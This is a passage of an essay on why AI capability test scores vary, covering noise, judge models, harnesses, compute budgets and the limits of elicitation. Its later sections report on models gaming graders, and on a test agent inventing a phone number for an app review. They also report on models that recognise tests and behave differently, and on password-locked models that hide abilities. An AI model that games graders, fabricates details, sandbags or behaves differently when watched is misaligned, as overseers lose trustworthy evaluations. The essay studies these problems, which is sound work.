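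Wang also measured both kinds of noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes much of the question noise. The remaining question noise is usually smaller than the answer noise, which evaluators can reduce by averaging many answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison of their total scores to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question, with this averaging, reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. This helps a company choosing between two models, but a company comparing one model with a fixed threshold has no second model to pair it with, so all of the question noise remains.

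### How far repeated runs can spread

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies (procedures for getting a model to work through a problem) on the same small model, running each configuration 30 times. The tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs. Someone who had run each strategy once would have picked the wrong one almost a quarter of the time. In the same kind of comparison between two models, the stronger one won 88% of the time.

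Evaluators often try to remove this variation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next piece of text. In this experiment, the middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases a wider one.

Potatmitis and colleagues also report that differences between whole runs account for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in results on individual questions. This is compatible with the 77% because the total variance includes the differences between easy and hard questions and between strong and weak systems, which are far larger than the differences between runs. Variation that is small compared with the gap between the best and worst systems can still make two close competitors change places. The 0.6% to 1.2% also covers only runs that went better or worse overall. Chance successes and failures on single questions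 presumably fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis left unexplained.

Some of the largest swings come from programming contests. The contest website Codeforces rates participants on a scale like that of chess, and AI developers have used these ratings to describe their models. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models three times each on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, a range of 349 points. A participant rated 349 points above another should finish ahead about 88% of the time. Kimi K2's average rating varied by only 29 points.

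The difference arises partly because the rating depends on a model's rank among the human participants. Few people solve anything in a hard contest, so one extra solution can move a model past hundreds of participants. In a contest from the hardest division, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points. That difference changes the average over eight contests by about 169 points.

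The choice of contests had an even larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 on contests from one division and 948 on contests from another. A difference in contests may help explain why DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and a later report gave 1,530 for the same version, although Zheng and colleagues don't establish the cause.

### Judges and wording

When one language model grades another, the grader's own tendencies affect the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined 141 answers that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. Three judge models decided whether each answer was safe, under several wordings of the grading instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, and disagreements between judges about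 particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors that took all these sources into account were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the usual ones. At those ratios, a score reported as 80%, give or take 4 points, should be 80%, give or take 8.5 to 13 points.

Adding questions doesn't correct for a lenient judge that grades everything, because all the scores are too high by a similar amount, just as outdated norms could have inflated all five of Smith's IQ scores. Adding judges works better. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost of the basic design. The largest design he considered would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

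Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *AgentLens* when they compared coding agents. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same sessions, in which those two models had done the work. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons. Each favoured its own family's model in 18% and its rival's in the other 5%. Both still preferred GPT-5.5 on average, so the choice of judge mattered most in close cases.

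Wording affects scores a lot on some tests and very little on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key rather than by a judge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But he cites earlier work in which formatting changes alone produced a 76-point spread. Evaluators can't tell in advance which kind of test they have, so they need to try at least a few wordings.

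Psychologists give people the same test more than once, and they also give them different versions of it to measure parallel-forms reliability. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues applied both ideas to AI models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount, from 5 to 15 tokens. They presented each choice 50 times and estimated the guaranteed amount at which the model was indifferent between the two options. Then they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the order of the options and whether the model saw all eleven amounts together.

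For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the indifference point hardly moved in either kind of test. For Claude Opus 5, it had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when the same prompt was repeated. Reversing the order of the options shifted it by 0.95 tokens, and showing the amounts together instead of separately shifted it by 1.46. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but this must be a slip, since a higher standard deviation means less stability. Someone who only repeated one prompt would have badly underestimated how much Opus 5's answers depended on the presentation.

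Attitude to risk is a tendency, not a capability, so these figures don't carry over to capability scores. But Mikaelson and colleagues' explanation for why newer models are stable might. They think these models increasingly just calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. Similarly, a model has no answer noise on a problem it always solves or never solves. The noise comes from problems at the edge of its ability, and a model close to a threshold may well face many of them.

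### Tests that hardly move

Several studies have found that a model's scores vary very little when the same test is repeated. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested whether language models can write correct instructions for particle-physics software, running ten models five times each on 28 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of a model's score across its five runs averaged 0.0126, and the largest was 0.0276.

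Each of the ten models had also been run once earlier to place it on the leaderboard. For three of them, that earlier score fell outside the range of the five repeats. Chance alone would produce about that many, because any one of six equivalent runs has a one-in-three probability of being the highest or the lowest.

Podivilov and colleagues found similar stability in their coding-agent test, which covers 16 programming scenarios, each with two types of simulated user. They ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times. Its average score was 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

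Underneath these steady totals, individual results changed quite often.

| Study | Repeated runs | Variation in the total | Variation in single results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Vempati | 5 runs of 10 models | SD of 0.0126 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 49 of 280 pass/fail results changed |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 5 runs of one model | SD of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100 | 16 of 32 pass/fail results changed |
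| Zheng and colleagues | 3 runs of 5 models | Range of up to 349 rating points | Up to 1,348 points in one contest |

Much of the contrast comes from adding up results across tasks. When a model gains a pass on one task and loses one on another, the total stays the same. Partial credit smooths the total further. In the physics test, a model that gets one critical field wrong fails the task but may keep most of its marks, and one failing answer scored as high as 0.96. Across the same runs, the number of passes varied by 0.94 tasks out of 28, or 3.4 percentage points, almost three times as much as the total marks.

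The index for coding agents averages six measures, only one of which is a strict pass rate. Assuming that the scenarios are independent, we estimate from the results for each scenario that this pass rate would vary by about 6 points from run to run. Averaging it with the five other measures reduces its effect on the index to about one point. The researchers traced 60.5% of the index's variance to the pass rate.

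The type of task also affects how much results vary by chance. Each answer in the physics test is a single short file, so chance has less effect than in a 32-step attack, where an early mistake can ruin every later step. A program also grades every physics answer the same way. The coding-agent test uses a model as a judge, but it is the same model each time, so the standard deviation of 0.94 doesn't include disagreements between judges.

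More tasks make a total steadier, but the totals on these two tests were steady even with only 28 and 32 items. This is partly because 231 of 280 results in the physics test and 16 of 32 in the coding-agent test were the same in every run. Different items might well have produced a different total. If a model passes half of 28 tasks, the basic formula gives a standard error of 9.4 points, far more than the run-to-run variation that Singh and Vempati measured. They also caution that their figures come from ten models running on their own hardware and may not apply elsewhere.

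A stable average score over many tasks is useful if the decision depends on the average, as when a laboratory chooses an assistant for routine work. But a developer worried about one dangerous task needs to know how often the model succeeds at that task, and the average can be stable whether the model succeeds at it never, sometimes or always.

### Choosing the best of ten

Companies often test several models, or several checkpoints of one model, and keep the one with the best score. This introduces an error even when every individual test is fair. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 60% on a test with 200 questions. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 points. Some of the ten will be lucky and others unlucky. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

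60 + 1.54 × 3.5 ≈ 65

The winner will score about 65%, although it is no better than the others. If the company retests it with new questions, its score will probably fall back towards 60%.

In practice the errors are partly correlated, because all ten models usually answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores without helping any one of them win. If half of the error variance is shared, the winner's expected advantage shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.8. Real models also differ in ability, so the top scorer is often better than average, but its score still tends to overstate the difference.

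When a low score is desirable, the same selection effect biases the result downward instead. If a developer tests ten equally capable checkpoints for hacking ability and releases the one that scores lowest, that model will score about 55% when its true score is 60%. If the threshold is 57%, the selection alone has produced a false negative. A developer that keeps adjusting and retesting one model until it passes faces much the same problem.

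Developers can also exploit selection. Messing cites evidence that some have submitted several versions of a model to a public leaderboard and published only the best result. The remedy is to choose a model with one test, then estimate how good or dangerous it is with a second test that has different questions. A company that plans to delete the other nine models should run the second test before it does so, while it can still change its mind.

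### When evaluators revise the test

A model's score can also change because the people who run the test have changed it. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

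p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. The upper end of the error range was over 20 hours. METR wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that it didn't believe this upper end, which it blamed on a shortage of long tasks in its test.

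The model's horizon for 80% success was only 27 minutes. These two values give a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very flat. At 55% success, the horizon is about 3 hours 25 minutes, so an error of five percentage points in the middle of the curve moves the headline figure by well over an hour.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimated horizon of Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

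METR also found a mistake in its own statistics. It had meant to choose the curve that best fitted the data, but its software added a penalty that pulled the result away from the best fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the error, which METR fixed on 3 March. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although nobody had rerun them.

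If a company had set a threshold of five hours, Opus 4.5 would have been below it on the first estimate and above it on the second, even though the model had not changed. A correction of 7% would have been enough to put it back below.

A company also can't convert an old threshold to the new version of a test by adding a fixed percentage. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 2.0 to 2.6, but the result suggests that the new version widens the differences between models.

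AISI had the same shortage of long tasks as METR. Its set of self-contained hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six are a random sample of long hacking tasks, the model's true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 61%, by the zero-success calculation applied in reverse. Repeating the same six tasks can't raise that lower limit. AISI says it is now building harder tests.

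Sometimes the scoring is wrong. Singh and Vempati found that two of their automatic scorers enforced requirements missing from the instructions. In one task, models had to save their output in a folder with a particular name that the instructions didn't give. None of the 42 model set-ups they tested passed. When they corrected the scorer and applied it to the same answers, four passed.

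## The same model tested under different conditions

A capability test records what a model did in one set-up. If that set-up lacks a tool, stops the model too early or discards its notes, repeating the test won't correct the systematic error. The same model may score much higher if it is later tested under better conditions. The clearest recent case involves a set of puzzle games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

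ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. A score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, so it is not simply the share of games solved. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, scored the model at both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two runs used different harnesses.

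In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning between requests. When a conversation grew long, that harness used compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
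| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures compare the best setting in each harness. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points instead of 37. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

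ARC Prize says the 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal interface, and the 99.9% shows how well it performs with memory features its developer designed for it. The second figure is more relevant to a release decision, because OpenAI's customers can use those features, but the first is fairer for comparing developers. Much of the press confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

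OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes two faults in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with this harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

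OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI looked for a fault because the low score didn't fit Sol's other achievements, such as finishing a Pokémon game. A developer testing for a dangerous capability, and hoping for a low score, may have no conflicting result to make it doubt the score.

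### Prompts, tools and harnesses

A prompt that works well on one model can work poorly on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one; guessing gives 0.5. Some questions that worked well on one model did little better than guessing on others. Using the same set of questions for every model lowered AUROC by up to 0.08, compared with choosing the best questions for each.

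*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest harness has the model alternate between thinking and acting, another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a full plan before it starts. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

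The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, as they do in Starace's primary analysis, the gap is 14 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but at the harder level Opus gained more from the elaborate harnesses than the two smaller Claude models did. He also cites an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

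The effect of tools is hard to separate from the effect of the harness that supplies them. Starace's simplest harness included a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the difference he found may come from the tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers, planners and search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

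### Attempts, computing budgets and further training

The most systematic evidence on attempts and computing comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

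| Benchmark | Gain from a budget above the usual one | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 11.7 points, from 1 million to 10 million tokens | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 points, from 64,000 to 5 million | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 points, from 7.3 million to 10 million | 10.4 points |
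| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 points, from 16 million to 30 million | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 points, from 16,000 to 10 million | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap because each new submission uses tokens, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. Even so, the usual budget was clearly too small on two of the benchmarks and about right on the other three. On HealthBench, a tester who allowed only one answer would have missed most of the available gain, however large the token budget.

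Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The 9.3-point figure still counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, even though the model couldn't tell which one. The test with feedback is closer to an attacker's situation, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

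Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last one's. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at that limit, meaning that doubling the budget added at least about 0.3 points.

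Further training changes the weights, so strictly speaking the tester is no longer measuring the same model. But anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, which is why Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for misuse before OpenAI published it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments with "password-locked" models, which researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password.

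Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. If nine conditions each reduce a model's performance by 5%, and the losses multiply, the model keeps 63% of its performance (0.95⁹). At 10% each, it keeps 39%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses this calculation as an illustration and notes that the conditions interact in practice. For example, extra computing can partly make up for not having a harness that divides the work between several agents. The paper also found that only 21.2% of full-text articles about reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. In the Standard harness, that setting alone could change Astra's score by more than 27 points.

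### Can a test establish an upper limit?

If better conditions can always raise a score, it is unclear how any test could show that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current evaluations cannot. A success shows that a model has at least the ability tested, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation, and there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. A model that has only some of the skills a task requires might also learn the rest from its prompt. They conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence of inability.

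The main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. It succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then built a better harness, called Project Naptime. With it, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several attempts.

As a matter of logic, failing a task doesn't prove that a model can't do it. Safety tests of bridges and medicines also fall short of proof, but people still rely on them. The argument therefore depends mainly on empirical premises about how often better methods turn failure into success, how large the improvement is, and whether testers can tell when they are close to the limit of what the model can do.

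These facts determine how much a failure should change anyone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has some dangerous ability, and that its testers would find the ability 90% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has it falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the testers would find the capability only 30% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls only to 41%. So a failure can be strong evidence that the capability is absent, but only if elicitation is good. Testers can roughly estimate their detection rate with password-locked models, where they know which capability is hidden. That estimate may be too optimistic, since a lock that researchers trained into a model could be easier to undo than whatever makes an ordinary model fail.

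The argument is weakest for narrow abilities under fixed conditions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can multiply two ten-digit numbers in one short reply without tools. If the model fails on all 300 random pairs it is given, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. The tester still has to try different prompts, but doesn't need to vary the tools, budget or number of attempts, because the question already fixes them. Helping someone carry out a cyberattack is a much broader ability, because a model could do it in many ways and a real attacker won't keep to the tester's conditions.

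The limits of weak models also seem easier to find. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving by the time it reached the 100-million-token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had hit a floor in its abilities. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than their successors. But a low score isn't enough to identify a weak model, since GPT-4 Turbo started at 5%. A flat curve shows a limit only for the condition that the testers varied. HealthBench scores barely changed with a larger budget but rose by 14 points with repeated submissions.

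Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers could, in principle, rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the right to train it further. A company can preserve these advantages by keeping its weights secure. Once it publishes the weights, attackers can do much of what the testers can, and they have more time. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet the standard even for hosted models, particularly if the attacker is a government.

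### A bounded claim with a safety margin

A developer can answer the argument by making a narrower claim. It needs to show only that likely users, with stated methods and budgets, will stay below the threshold, not what the most capable version of the model could ever do. It can also add a safety margin for improvements that its testers didn't find.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 12% after serious elicitation. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in budget added 11.7 points on average. If the same rate applied, an attacker with a hundred times the testers' budget would reach about 35%, still below the threshold. If someone also found a harness that added 28 points, as in Starace's largest gap, the score would be about 63%, above the threshold.

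That calculation probably overstates how much a better harness would add, because Starace's gap compares the worst of three harnesses with the best, and serious testers would already have tried several. A better estimate would come from models that were strongly elicited at release and that other people then tried to improve. Astra's 37 points and GPT-4 Turbo's 66 show that a margin taken from one benchmark can be far too small for another.

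The claim also needs an expiry date. A company that hosts a model can retest it every few months, so its safety margin has to cover only the better methods people discover between tests. For published weights, the margin has to cover every later improvement in methods, and nobody has a good way to estimate that total.

I think the reply rebuts the general form of Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion, at least for misuse of hosted models, where only the abilities that people can draw out matter. It is a weaker answer to their concern about systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester had found.

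### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can bias a score if the model behaves differently as a result. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, look for ways to please the grader, or take less care because it thinks the situation is fake. Repeating the test won't reveal the bias if the model recognises the test every time.

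Recent models are fairly good at telling evaluations from other interactions. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, a little over half of them from evaluations, and measured AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

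A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study, published on 3 November, that compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real programming sessions. Depending on the model, they mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

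All six models did worse in the test than in real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, although people usually worry that models will behave better under observation. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match the tests with real sessions only approximately.

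A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its reasoning text gives only a minimum estimate of its awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

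Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had recognised a test without saying so. They trained a model to put a certain symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal state. None predicted the symbol consistently better than chance, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

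Anthropic uses internal measurements of this kind. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found that the model's awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the report doesn't estimate how much those choices changed the results, or in which direction.

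That complaint is fair, because a rate of awareness doesn't determine the size of the bias. Let a be the share of cases in which the model recognises a test, in the test itself and in real use, and let d be the change in its success rate when it does. Then

bias = (a in the test − a in real use) × d

Suppose a model judges that it is being tested in 70% of test runs and 14% of real uses, and that this judgment lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points. The test score is then about 11 points too low, because (0.70 − 0.14) × 20 ≈ 11. If the judgment doesn't affect success, the test score is not biased. This calculation assumes that the effect is the same size in both settings and that the judgment causes the drop in success. Researchers can check the causal assumption only by experiment.

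Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing statements of this awareness hardly changed the answers of open-weight models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered a tempting shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

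Most of these experiments concern tendencies, so they don't show how far evaluation awareness distorts capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

### Scores that are too high

A test can also overstate what a model can do if the test questions, or close paraphrases of them, appear in the training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model could solve 40% of new questions, but 20% of the test has leaked and the model has memorized all those answers. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. Exposure is common. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies in which researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT within a year.

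Keeping test questions secret doesn't fully prevent misleading scores. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones, which will raise its score by more than its ability to do real work. An agent with internet access may also find the solution online instead of working it out.

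Some models exploit the grader. When Peralice asked Fable 5.2 to make a piece of code run faster, the model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the test timed. Models differ greatly in how often they do this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured such behaviour in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that used an easily exploited test to choose between these models could pick the one that was best at exploiting it.

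Inflated scores also weaken the more secure half of Barnett and Thiergart's argument, that a success sets a lower limit on a model's ability. This holds only if the model really did the task. When a test measures dangerous abilities, inflated scores produce false alarms, which testers can investigate by reading the records of successful runs and writing new questions. Testers have less reason to check a low score, even though leaked answers can raise the score on the same test that a missing tool lowers, so that the two errors partly cancel out.

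### Testing outside the laboratory

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. These evaluations use long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, with few runs, and people closely read what the agent did. People may also step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, whereas a benchmark would record a failure.

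In their first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It had to write the code, sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get through the review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for the review process, which a test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed. The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

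Evaluations this realistic have a sample of one. A single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and a single failure with one as high as 95%. Other groups can't repeat the conditions exactly, because websites and online information change. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. Open-world evaluations are therefore better at giving early warning of an ability than at ruling one out. Repeating them can also burden outsiders. Twenty more runs of the app experiment would have put twenty more test apps into Apple's review queue. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, and they advise app stores to prepare for agents that submit spam in bulk.

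## How an AI model's abilities differ from a child's developing intelligence

A better harness or a larger budget can raise a model's score without changing its weights. Children, by contrast, grow and learn between tests, so a new score may reflect a change in the child. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith report that some of the rises and falls in children's IQ scores accompany changes in the brain, which suggests they are not just measurement error.

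Training is the closest a model comes to growing up. It happens before release and again when the developer trains a new version. Between releases, the weights usually stay fixed. If a model's score changes while its weights are fixed, the cause must be chance, the test itself, or the tools, instructions and computing resources used with the model.

### Why an IQ needs an age group

An IQ score compares a child with other children of the same age:

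IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average for that age) / (standard deviation for that age)

Suppose the average eight-year-old scores 40 points on a test, the average ten-year-old scores 50, and the standard deviation is 8 at both ages. A child who scores 40 at eight has an IQ of 100. If the same child still scores 40 at ten, their IQ has fallen to 81, although they can do everything they could do before. To stay at 100, the child has to gain 10 points, so a stable IQ means growth at the usual pace.

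A model has no age group, so the formula has nothing to compare it with. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned age groups to AI agents anyway in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*. They built ten browser-based subtests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which an agent completes by clicking and typing. They told each agent to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16, then scored it against the norms for that age. The table gives GPT-5.4's results, converted to the IQ scale.

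| Age norms used | Raw total (0 to 1) | Full-scale IQ | Verbal knowledge | Working memory | Visual and fluid reasoning | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.53 | 131 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 120 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
| 13 | 0.46 | 102 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 103 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 |

The same model gets an IQ of 131 when compared with seven-year-olds and 103 when compared with sixteen-year-olds, with almost the same raw total. The totals aren't strictly comparable because older ages start at harder items, so the working-memory scores are cleaner evidence. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on both memory subtests at every age, but its working-memory index still fell from 180 to 167 as the comparison age rose, because older children remember more.

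An index of 180 is also hard to take literally. About one child in 20 million would score that high in a normal distribution, and no publisher could test enough children to verify that rate.

Telling the agents to act younger changed their raw scores little. Shen and colleagues then added detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning for each age band, derived from records of real children's speech and writing. Under these limits, GPT-5.4's total score rose steadily with the assigned age, from 0.41 for ages 6–8 to 0.50 for ages 15–17, but two open-weight models showed no clear trend. The "age" in this experiment is a setting, and removing the limits restores the original behaviour.

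A tester could instead compare a model with adults or with other models. Adult norms would give the model's rank among adults on that test. Norms based on other models would go out of date with each round of releases, so a model could drop from the top tenth to the bottom half in a year even if its abilities stayed the same.

### Measurement invariance

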